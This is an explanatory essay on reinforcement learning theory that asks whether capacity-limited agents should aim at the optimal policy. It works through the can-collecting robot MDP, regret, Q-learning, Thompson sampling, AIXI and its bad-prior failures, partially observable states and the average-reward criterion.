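# Why learners with limited capacity may need targets other than the optimal policy

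## What an optimal policy is and what it assumes about the agent

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by acting and observing the results, to collect as much reward as possible. Its theory grew out of the mathematics of sequential decisions and inherited its standard of success, the optimal policy. This is a rule of behaviour that does at least as well as every other rule from every situation the agent may face. People, animals, robots and computer programs have finite memory, experience and time to think, and in most problems of practical interest they never reach that standard. Some researchers think such agents should still aim at the optimal policy and come as close as they can, while others hold various views on which the agents' limits change what they should aim at.

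### States, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from one formal model, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot decides what to do based only on whether its battery charge is high or low. On a high charge, it can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. On a low charge, it can also go home to recharge. The robot earns one point for each can, but loses three if its battery runs flat during a search and someone has to rescue it.

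Sutton and Barto leave the remaining numbers open, so suppose that searching brings in two cans per period on average and waiting brings in one. Suppose also that searching on a high charge leaves the battery low half the time, and that searching on a low charge ends in a rescue half the time. When the robot is rescued, it collects no cans for that period and starts the next with a full battery.

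A policy gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and the robot has six policies of this plain kind. To compare them one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward:

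$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the average of this sum when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this value equals the average undiscounted total reward over a run that has a one in ten chance of ending after each step. The six policies have the following values at that discount factor.

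| On a high charge | On a low charge | Value from high | Value from low |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 13.79 | 12.41 |
| search | wait | 11.82 | 10.00 |
| wait | wait | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| wait | recharge | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| wait | search | 10.00 | 7.27 |
| search | search | 8.75 | 6.25 |

The policy in the top row has the highest value in both columns, so it is the optimal policy for this robot, however full the battery is at the start.

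The robot's best action on a low charge depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is below two thirds, waiting is better, because the trip home earns nothing now and later gains count for little. Recharging is better for every γ between two thirds and 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that, like recharging here, is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1; *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) outlines the proof.

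### Why one policy can be best from every state

In a table like the one above, at least one policy must be best from every charge. This isn't obvious, since one policy might have been best from a high charge and another from a low one, but it follows from classical theory. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) summarises the result that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic (it never chooses actions at random) and stationary (it always does the same thing in the same state). The argument for the finite case is short.

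Take any policy and look at one state. Suppose that some other action, followed by a return to the old policy, would give a higher value there. Switching to that action raises the value of the state. It cannot lower the value of any other state, since the others depend on this choice only through later visits to the state that has just improved. So the agent faces no trade-off between states and can go on making such changes one at a time. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the process has to stop, and it stops at a policy whose values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

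$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here $p(s',r \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ with reward $r$. The value of a state is the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For the robot on a low charge, recharging gives 0.9 × 13.79 = 12.41. Waiting one period and then acting optimally gives 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 12.17, and searching gives 11.29. The equation has exactly one solution, and any policy that always picks a maximising action is optimal.

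The argument assumes that the agent can tell the states apart and can set its action in each state independently of its actions in the others. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out that an agent that sees only part of the state may have no policy that is best from every starting state. The same can be true of any agent that can represent only some of the possible policies.

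### What it takes to reach the optimum

Whether an optimal policy exists depends on the environment and the full set of policies, not on whether a given agent can reach it. Sutton and Barto write that solving the Bellman equation outright relies on three assumptions that are "rarely true in practice": the agent knows accurately how the environment works, it has the computing resources to finish the calculation, and the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. They add that the agent is also limited by its memory and by how much computation it can do in a single step.

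The agent needs enough experience to identify the optimal policy. A visitor with one week in a city of two hundred restaurants will not find out which is best, and trying a new one means giving up a dinner at the best place found so far. The can-collecting robot has the same difficulty. It doesn't know in advance how often searching on a low charge ends in a rescue, and it can learn this only by risking rescues. The experience required becomes extreme in larger problems. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent controlling a physical system would have to learn the laws of motion almost perfectly before it knew its environment exactly.

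The agent also needs a representation that can hold the policy. A commuter who can remember only one rule, "take the ring road after eight", cannot store the best route for every combination of hour, weather and roadworks, even if a friend with all the traffic records recited it. The robot's policy fits in a table with two entries. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so a table with one byte for each would fill a hundred million terabytes. An agent that cannot store such a table has to use a formula with fewer adjustable numbers than there are positions, so adjusting them for one position also changes its play in others. Nor can an agent follow a policy that depends on differences it cannot perceive or remember.

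Limited computation can keep an agent from finding an optimal policy even when it knows everything about its environment. Similarly, a person can understand how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving the Bellman equation for backgammon would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Faster computers would shorten that time without reducing the number of positions in the game.

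The last requirement is enough time to choose an action. A driver who sees the car in front brake has perhaps a second to react, so the best manoeuvre is useless if it takes three seconds to work out. An agent can save time by using more memory. If it has stored the long-run value of every action in every state, it only has to look up the action with the highest value in its current state, whereas without those stored values it has to search ahead each time.

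"Capacity" is the usual term for any of these resources, and an agent can have plenty of one and very little of another, so it helps to check which one an author means. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, formalize the general idea of limited capacity. They start from the set of all possible mappings from histories to actions. Limited resources restrict the designer to a much smaller set of agents. The optimal policy is in the full set but may not be in the smaller one.

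### Three things that "goal" can mean

The robot's owner wants cans off the office floor, and the robot maximises points. While it is still learning, the robot also tries to find things out, such as how risky it is to search for cans when its battery is low. People ordinarily call all three the robot's goal, but giving them separate names makes much of the disagreement over optimal policies easier to follow.

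The owner's wish is the designer's objective, the standard someone ultimately uses to judge the behaviour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats separately the case where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does. For animals, evolution can take the designer's place. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues use evolutionary success as the standard and separate it from the rewards the animal pursues.

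The internal reward is the quantity that the agent itself maximises. Most work assumes that it matches the designer's objective, but the two can differ by accident or on purpose. Accidental differences arise because people are bad at writing down what they want, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function only as evidence of the designer's real aim. Sorg and colleagues make the two differ on purpose in a simulation of a bird that forages for worms. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten, but the bird may receive an additional internal reward for actions it has not tried lately. Sutton and Barto, by contrast, would reward a chess program only for winning, since a program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Their advice seems sound for an agent that can work out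 how to win, but Sorg and colleagues have in mind agents that can't.

The learning target is what the agent tries to find out in order to act. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) describes it as a collection of statistics about the environment that the agent might aim to learn, and adds that it need not be the purpose of learning. The robot could try to learn every probability in its environment, learn only which action is best when its charge is low, or find any action that earns at least one point per period. These are three different learning targets, but the designer's objective and the internal reward are the same for all three.

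Proposals that depart from the optimal policy differ in what they change. Some keep the objective and look for the best policy or program among those the agent can run. Others replace the learning target with one that is easier to learn. This is related to satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. Another approach changes the agent's internal reward so that a limited agent does better on the original objective.

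### Regret and information

Two measurements recur in these debates, one for what a learner loses and one for what it has learned.

Regret is the reward lost by comparison with a stated rival, usually the optimal policy. If a learner goes through $K$ separate runs, or episodes, and uses policy $\pi_k$ in the $k$-th, its regret is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \bigr)$$

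where $s_1$ is the state at the start of a run. Suppose the can-collecting robot starts each run on a high charge and waits whenever the charge is low. By the table it loses just under two points a run, so nearly twenty over ten runs. If it then switches to recharging, its regret stops growing. Since the learner does not know its environment beforehand, Arumugam and colleagues average this quantity over all the environments that the learner considers possible, each weighted by its probability, and call the result Bayesian regret. The choice of rival does a good deal of work in either version. A robot with no battery gauge and no memory cannot follow the top row of the table, so its regret against that row keeps growing however long it learns. Measured against the best policy open to such a robot, the same behaviour might show no regret at all.

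Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, which are roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to remove it. For a quantity $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$, it is $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a card drawn from a full pack has log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Learning the card's suit leaves thirteen possible cards, or about 3.7 bits of uncertainty, so the suit gives 2 bits of information about the card. The colour gives 1 bit. A witness who reports the colour but is wrong one time in ten gives only about 0.53 bits, and one who guesses blindly gives none.

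The difference between learning targets can be measured in bits. Identifying an environment exactly takes as many bits as the environment has entropy. Arumugam and colleagues note that this may far exceed what an agent can take in, and it may even be infinite. For example, the robot's chance of a rescue could be any number between 0 and 1, and in general no finite number of bits specifies such a number exactly. Knowing which of three actions is best on a low charge, by contrast, takes at most log₂ 3 bits of information, or about 1.6. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) builds on this idea in its account of data-efficient agents, which covers what information an agent should seek and what it should retain.

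Sutton and Barto accept that agents seldom reach the optimal policy but still treat it as "an ideal that agents can only approximate". Abel and colleagues think the field is too used to picturing learning as a search that ends when the agent finds the solution, and they ask how to think about learning when no optimal solution can be found. This raises the question of whether an optimum that agents cannot reach is still the right target.

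## The case for keeping the optimal policy as the target

Suppose an office has two can-collecting robots, one with a battery gauge and one without. The robot with the gauge follows the optimal policy, which is worth 13.79 points starting from a high charge. The other has to behave the same way whatever its charge. If it never acts at random, it must either always search or always wait. Waiting is better, and is worth 10 points. The owner can compare this with the optimal policy and see that a gauge would be worth 3.79 points.

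Different agents can be measured against the optimal policy because it depends on the environment and the rewards, not on the machine, so it stays the same when the hardware improves. Chess players have such a standard for endgames. Tablebases list the result of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, so anyone can check a grandmaster's moves and a phone app's moves against the same list.

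### Aiming without arriving

A target can be useful even if nobody reaches it. A delivery firm with a thousand stops may never find the shortest route, but it can shorten the one it has. Mathematicians can often prove that a route's length is within a percent or two of the minimum without knowing the shortest route.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has separate names for the ideal and for what a machine could calculate. An agent with perfect rationality takes the best action in every state. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write this as

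$$f_{opt} = \arg\max_f V(f, E, U)$$

Here $f$ is any rule that turns what the agent has observed into actions, $E$ is the environment, $U$ scores the course of events, and $V$ is the expected score. The formula doesn't include the machine that has to run $f$. An agent with calculative rationality has a program that would eventually work out the best action, however long that takes. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game is rational in this sense, but it would lose on time before making its first move.

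Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, report an argument that striving for perfect rationality is futile. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's halting problem imply that there are questions no machine can settle, so no machine can be perfectly rational about everything. This argument seems too quick, because unsolvable problems don't stop an agent from getting closer to the optimum on other problems. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's more practical reason for preferring bounded optimality, where the target is the best program the machine can run, is that an answer is useless if it comes too late.

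### Where the shortfall comes from

With the optimal policy as the reference point, one can also ask why an agent falls short. Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet set out a three-part answer for machine learning in 2008, and it carries over to policies. Let $\pi_C$ be the best policy in the agent's policy class, $\pi_D$ the policy in that class that looks best on the agent's data, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the agent ends up with. Then

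$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{(V^{*} - V^{\pi_C})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(V^{\pi_C} - V^{\pi_D})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{(V^{\pi_D} - V^{\hat\pi})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Suppose the robot without a gauge needs few rescues in its first week. It then estimates that searching all the time is best, so it scores 8.75 points instead of 13.79. Of the 5.04 points it loses, 3.79 are approximation error, because no policy available to it scores above 10. The other 1.25 are estimation error, which more experience would remove. There is no optimisation error because comparing two policies takes almost no computation. A backgammon program can have optimisation error if it has a good formula and plenty of recorded games but stops adjusting the formula's numbers too early.

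Approximation error is easy to see in prediction. Hüllermeier and colleagues contrast the predictor that makes the best guess in every case with the one that does best on average among those the learner can represent. The second predictor may still be wrong in many cases.

Each error has a different remedy: a richer policy class, more experience, or more computation. These remedies can conflict, since a richer class contains more policies that look good by luck, and the agent needs more data to rule them out. A designer with a fixed budget therefore can't always reduce all three errors at once. But without the optimal policy in the equation, the approximation term disappears, and the designer loses the evidence that the robot needs a gauge.

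### Guarantees for algorithms that aim at the optimum

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of every action in every state. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

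The entry moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the table currently has it. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the whole table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1. They assumed that

- the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1;
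- the table has a separate entry for each state and action;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the fractions α for each entry add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Under these assumptions, the agent doesn't need to know how the environment works, and it can behave quite badly while it learns. The can-collecting robot needs only five entries, but the theorem gives no limit on how long it takes to learn even those.

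Thompson sampling comes with a guarantee about regret. At each step the agent draws one environment at random from those it considers possible, in proportion to their current probabilities, and takes the action that would be best there. It thus tries an action about as often as it thinks that action might be the best. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a bound in 2016 for problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, such as restaurants:

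$$\text{Bayesian regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\,H(A^*)\,T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of choices, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $H(A^*)$ is the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best, measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that their random variation is independent across choices, and that the true environment is sampled from the agent's initial beliefs. The agent must also be able to make the draws and find the best action exactly.

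For two hundred restaurants, each equally likely to be the best, the bound on total loss is about 23 times the square root of the number of dinners. This doesn't help a visitor with one week, who could lose at most 7 points and gets a bound of 61. Over 10,000 dinners, the average loss is at most 0.23 points a dinner, and this limit keeps falling towards zero with more dinners. A diner who settles for a restaurant 0.05 points below the best loses 0.05 points every night, so anyone with enough nights does better by aiming for the best. The bound doesn't guarantee that Thompson sampling comes out ahead until about 212,000 dinners, or 580 years, though in practice it may do so much sooner.

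### AIXI, the optimal agent for an unknown environment

These guarantees cover particular kinds of environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out a far more general agent called AIXI. It assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\dots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

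The expression is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. It takes in the agent's actions $a$ and outputs percepts $e$, each consisting of an observation and a reward $r$. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce the future percepts under consideration. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor due to Ray Solomonoff. The bracket adds up the future rewards. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI plans ahead by averaging over what it might see and choosing the best action at each step.

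Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one. It predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. With weights of 8 and 1, left scores 8 and right scores 5, so AIXI presses left.

No agent, including AIXI, can earn the most reward in every environment. Hutter gives the example of two worlds, each with two buttons. In one world the left button leads to reward forever and the right button to none, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in may lose everything with its first move. AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. An agent's weighted average is called its *universal intelligence*, and in principle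 any agent could be scored this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound of this measure.

No algorithm can carry out AIXI's calculation. The sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. An algorithm can approximate the sum by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that produces the right output. The total will rise towards the true value, but there is no way to know how much weight is still missing, and it might be enough to reverse the ranking of two actions.

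Even so, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with an agent that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for the first several steps and then acts arbitrarily. With a discount factor of 0.9 and scores scaled from 0 to 1, a table covering 44 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score. However, nobody can work out the table's entries, and there would be about eighteen trillion of them even if each step brought one of only two possible percepts.

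### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter also describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It limits computing time per step to $t$ and program length to $l$ bits. The programs it uses output both an action and an estimate of the reward they will earn.

1. Before it acts, AIXItl goes through all strings of a fixed length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never claims more than its true expected reward under AIXI's weighting.
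2. It discards every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs for time $t$, and gives a claim of zero to any that haven't finished.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

The winning claim is at least as high as the claim of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. But the computing time per step grows as $t \cdot 2^l$. If each program of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, gets a thousandth of a second, one step takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, or about three billion times the age of the universe. The initial search for proofs typically takes even longer.

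AIXItl also has weaknesses that a faster computer would not fix. Hutter points out that it passes over a program that acts well but can't justify its actions with a provable claim. It may also switch mid-plan to a program that cannot continue the plan, much as a chess player struggles to take over someone else's game. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a set of initial weights under which AIXItl takes no action at all. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, drops the limit on program length, which makes the variants more general but not more practical. Hutter considers it real progress to have reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions", but those are the difficult questions for an agent with little computing power.

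### What a bad prior does to AIXI

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine. Changing the language changes AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has seen anything. This hardly matters for pure prediction, where a change of language adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that it can be ruinous for an agent, although Hutter had expected the effect there to be slight too.

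For any computable policy, good or bad, one can build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but stops all reward forever once the agent departs from it. One can then choose a programming language in which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI gives it a high prior weight. AIXI could discover that departing is safe only by doing it, and it never does. Everything it sees fits this environment exactly as well as the normal one, so the environment keeps its weight however long AIXI runs.

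For a threshold of 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the threatening environment holds about 95 per cent of the weight. AIXI then values departing from the policy at less than 0.05, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong. AIXI would follow it and do worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because threats to later rewards don't affect its choices.

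This also undermines the universal scale. An AIXI that uses one language can score close to the minimum on a scale that uses another, and every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some scale. Hutter also argued that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies act differently at some point, then for either action, some computable environment leads to that point and then gives full reward forever after that action and none after the other. So neither policy can be at least as good as the other in every environment.

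Leike and Hutter review the other candidates for a general criterion as well.

| Criterion | What it demands | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in the environment the agent is in | The agent must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival is as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Maximal universal intelligence | The highest weighted average over all computable environments | It depends on the choice of machine |
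| Self-optimisation | Average reward approaches the best possible in every environment | No policy achieves this in all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the optimal value goes to zero in every environment | No deterministic policy achieves it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero on average over time | AIXI lacks it, though an agent with added exploration has it |

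The most direct way to address bad priors is to explore more, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, the agent in the last row, does. BayesExp approaches the optimum on average whatever the language, but to do so it must sometimes take actions that it predicts will probably be very harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the criterion by falling into a trap where every action is equally worthless, because any policy is optimal there. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIQI, a more recent universal agent that predicts the return from each action directly and explores with a set probability.

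Another reply is to restrict the environments. In MDPs where no mistake is permanent, an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior converges to the optimum if it looks far enough ahead. Without this restriction, AIXI still learns the true value of its own policy, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

Another option is to exclude the contrived languages, but nobody has found a convincing way to pick out the natural ones. Requiring that each language can simulate the other with a short program doesn't help much, because with a threshold of 0.05, the language with the threat needs only 5 extra bits to simulate an ordinary one. If the bad policy is simple, the ordinary language can also simulate the one with the threat using a short program.

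These results seem to count against AIXI more than against the optimal policy. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it fails here because it never collects the information it needs. To say that the bit-predicting AIXI does badly is to say that another policy would earn more in the same environment, which already treats the optimal policy as the standard. Ranking agents across all environments is harder because it requires deciding how much weight to give each environment. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard", but only relative to a chosen universal Turing machine.

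### Universal agents inside their environment

AIXI is also defined as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions the common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real agent is part of its world, which may contain other agents like it. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses may not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

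The simplest fix is to treat the agent's actions and percepts as one sequence and predict both. Wyeth and Hutter test this on a trivial environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. It is an open question whether the agent would ever choose such sequences itself. After a standard rescaling of the probabilities, the agent learns every deterministic environment.

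Wyeth and Hutter prefer a repair that uses reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same device. They may answer at random where any definite answer would refute itself. An AIXI agent with such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind among its hypotheses, and an algorithm can approximate this agent better the longer it runs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continue the research on these constructions.

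*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. It shows that being part of the world can change which action is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Classical game theory recommends betrayal even when the players are identical copies of one program. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, so they also disagree about which policy is optimal in such cases.

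Such agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of the reflective-oracle version of AIXI and consider it serious.

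## Why a limited agent may have no single best policy

The six policies of the can-collecting robot can be ranked, because of any two, the one with the higher value from a high charge never has the lower value from a low charge. Other policies can't always be ranked. One policy is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state, so if each of two policies does better in a different state, neither ranks above the other. For this reason Sutton and Barto call the ordering of policies partial. An agent that can choose from all policies always has one that is best in every state, but an agent with a restricted policy class often doesn't.

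The robot without a battery gauge is an example if we allow it to act at random, which the previous section did not. Suppose it searches with some fixed probability in each period and otherwise waits. If it starts with a high charge, its best policy is to search about 14 per cent of the time, which is worth 10.42 points, compared with 10 for always waiting. If it starts with a low charge, the same policy is worth only 8.89 points, while always waiting is still worth 10, so no probability of searching is best from both charges.

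The usual proof that a best policy exists relies on improving the action in one state without changing the actions in other states. The robot can't do this without a gauge, because if it searches more when its charge is high, it also searches more when its charge is low. Sutton and Barto consider the loss of this step the root cause of the difficulty.

### Two rooms that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses very small examples to show how much an agent can lose when it confuses two states. In the simplest, the two states can be thought of as identical-looking rooms, A and B. In room A, action 1 earns +1 and takes the agent to the other room, while action 2 earns −1 and leaves it where it is. In room B, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

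With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can see which room it is in earns +1 at every step, which is worth 10. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart and always takes action 1 earns at most a single +1, and then −1 forever. If it takes action 1 with probability $p$ each time, the values of the two rooms satisfy

$$V_A = p\,(1 + 0.9V_B) + (1-p)(-1 + 0.9V_A)$$

$$V_B = p\,(-1 + 0.9V_B) + (1-p)(1 + 0.9V_A)$$

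and solving these gives

$$V_A = \frac{(2p-1)(1-1.8p)}{0.1}, \qquad V_B = \frac{(1-2p)(1.8p-0.8)}{0.1}$$

The first expression is highest at $p$ ≈ 0.528 and the second at $p$ ≈ 0.472. An agent that starts in A does slightly better by favouring action 1, because its first action is then more likely to be right.

| Agent | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| sees which room it is in | 10 | 10 |
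| always takes action 1 | −8 | −10 |
| always takes action 2 | −10 | −8 |
| tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| takes action 1 with probability 0.528 | 0.028 | −0.083 |
| takes action 1 with probability 0.472 | −0.083 | 0.028 |
| alternates, starting with action 1 | 10 | 8 |

The conflict between the two starting rooms is tiny here, but it can be much larger. Singh and colleagues describe another problem in which an action earns 100 in one of two identical-looking states and loses 100 in the other, while the other action does the reverse. Conflicts can also arise between observations, which are the things the agent can tell apart. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the average value of the states that could produce it, weighted by how often the agent is in each. Changing the policy can change both these weights and the values of the states. In another example, the agent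 has only one decision to make, and choosing one action more often raises the value of one observation but lowers the value of another.

### What randomness and memory are worth

In an ordinary MDP an agent never needs to act at random, but in the two rooms a coin toss is worth 8 points more than the best fixed action, whether from A or from B. Singh and colleagues compare this to game theory, where a player who can't see the opponent's move may have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who notices.

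Algorithms may do much worse even when the agent's view of the state is only slightly incomplete. If the rewards are $R$ and $-R$ instead of 1 and −1, an agent with a fixed action loses at least $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ by confusing the two rooms, and this loss grows without limit as $R$ grows. Multiplying the rewards can make almost any loss large, so this alone doesn't prove much. But the loss is also large relative to the range of possible totals. With rewards of 1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 18 points, while the best and worst possible totals are only 20 points apart.

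Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the optimal policy here, because its table has only one entry for each action, whichever room the agent is in. Singh and colleagues prove that the entries still converge if the agent explores with fixed probabilities, but the final values depend on those probabilities. If the agent takes action 1 on 60 per cent of steps, it spends 60 per cent of its time in room B, where action 1 loses. The table then settles at 1.6 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. An agent that follows this table will always take action 2, which the table values at 2 points, but it will get −8 or −10. If it had taken action 1 on 40 per cent of steps instead, the table would have favoured action 1.

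A single bit of memory helps the agent far more than the coin does. The agent only has to remember its last action and take the other one, without ever finding out which room it is in. Suppose it starts with action 1. From A, it is right every time. From B, it makes one mistake, stays in B, and is right from then on.

Singh and colleagues nevertheless exclude memory from most of their analysis. They argue that once an agent has memory, it may as well try to infer the hidden state from its past observations. Methods for doing so usually assume that the number of states is known, and they can require a lot of computation and data. They concede that excluding memory is "somewhat arbitrary" and justified only by the computation it saves. With memory excluded, the agent in the example may seem to need randomness when it really needs one more bit of memory.

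### Average reward

If no policy is best from every state, choosing one requires deciding how much each state matters. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that the standard theory leaves this decision out. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and an objective function that gives each candidate a single number. The usual discounted definition of an optimal policy instead gives each policy one number per state. If the agent can represent every policy, one of them has the highest value in every state. Otherwise, "best representable policy" usually has no definite meaning.

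Their argument concerns continuing tasks, which don't divide into separate runs. Examples are managing a warehouse's stock or controlling the temperature of a data centre. In a task with separate runs, the total reward per run is a natural objective. For continuing tasks, they propose the average reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s)$$

Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $d_\pi(s)$ is the fraction of time the agent spends there in the long run. The policy therefore determines how much each state counts. In the two rooms, an agent that takes action 1 with probability $p$ spends a fraction $1-p$ of its time in A and $p$ in B. Its average reward is $-(2p-1)^2$, so the fair coin, $p = 1/2$, is best. The robot without a gauge should always wait. If its battery starts full, occasional searching increases its reward at first, but in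 the long run the robot would spend half its time on a low charge and lose more there than it gains on a high one.

An agent that maximises average reward can still compare individual actions by adding up the differences between the rewards that follow each one and its average reward. An action is good if it leads to better rewards than usual for a while. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with ten servers and a queue of customers who pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on their priority. Accepting a customer who pays 1 brings a reward now, but may leave no server free for one who pays 8. Their algorithm learned when to turn customers away, and after two million steps it estimated its average reward at about 2.31 per step.

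One might hope to keep discounting and simply average the discounted values over the states that the agent visits. This turns out to be the same objective:

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

Sutton and Barto explain this by symmetry. Over an endless run, each reward counts in full towards the return from the step just before it, with weight γ towards the return from the step before that, then γ², and so on. These weights add up to the same total for every reward, so changing the discount factor rescales the policies' scores without changing their ranking.

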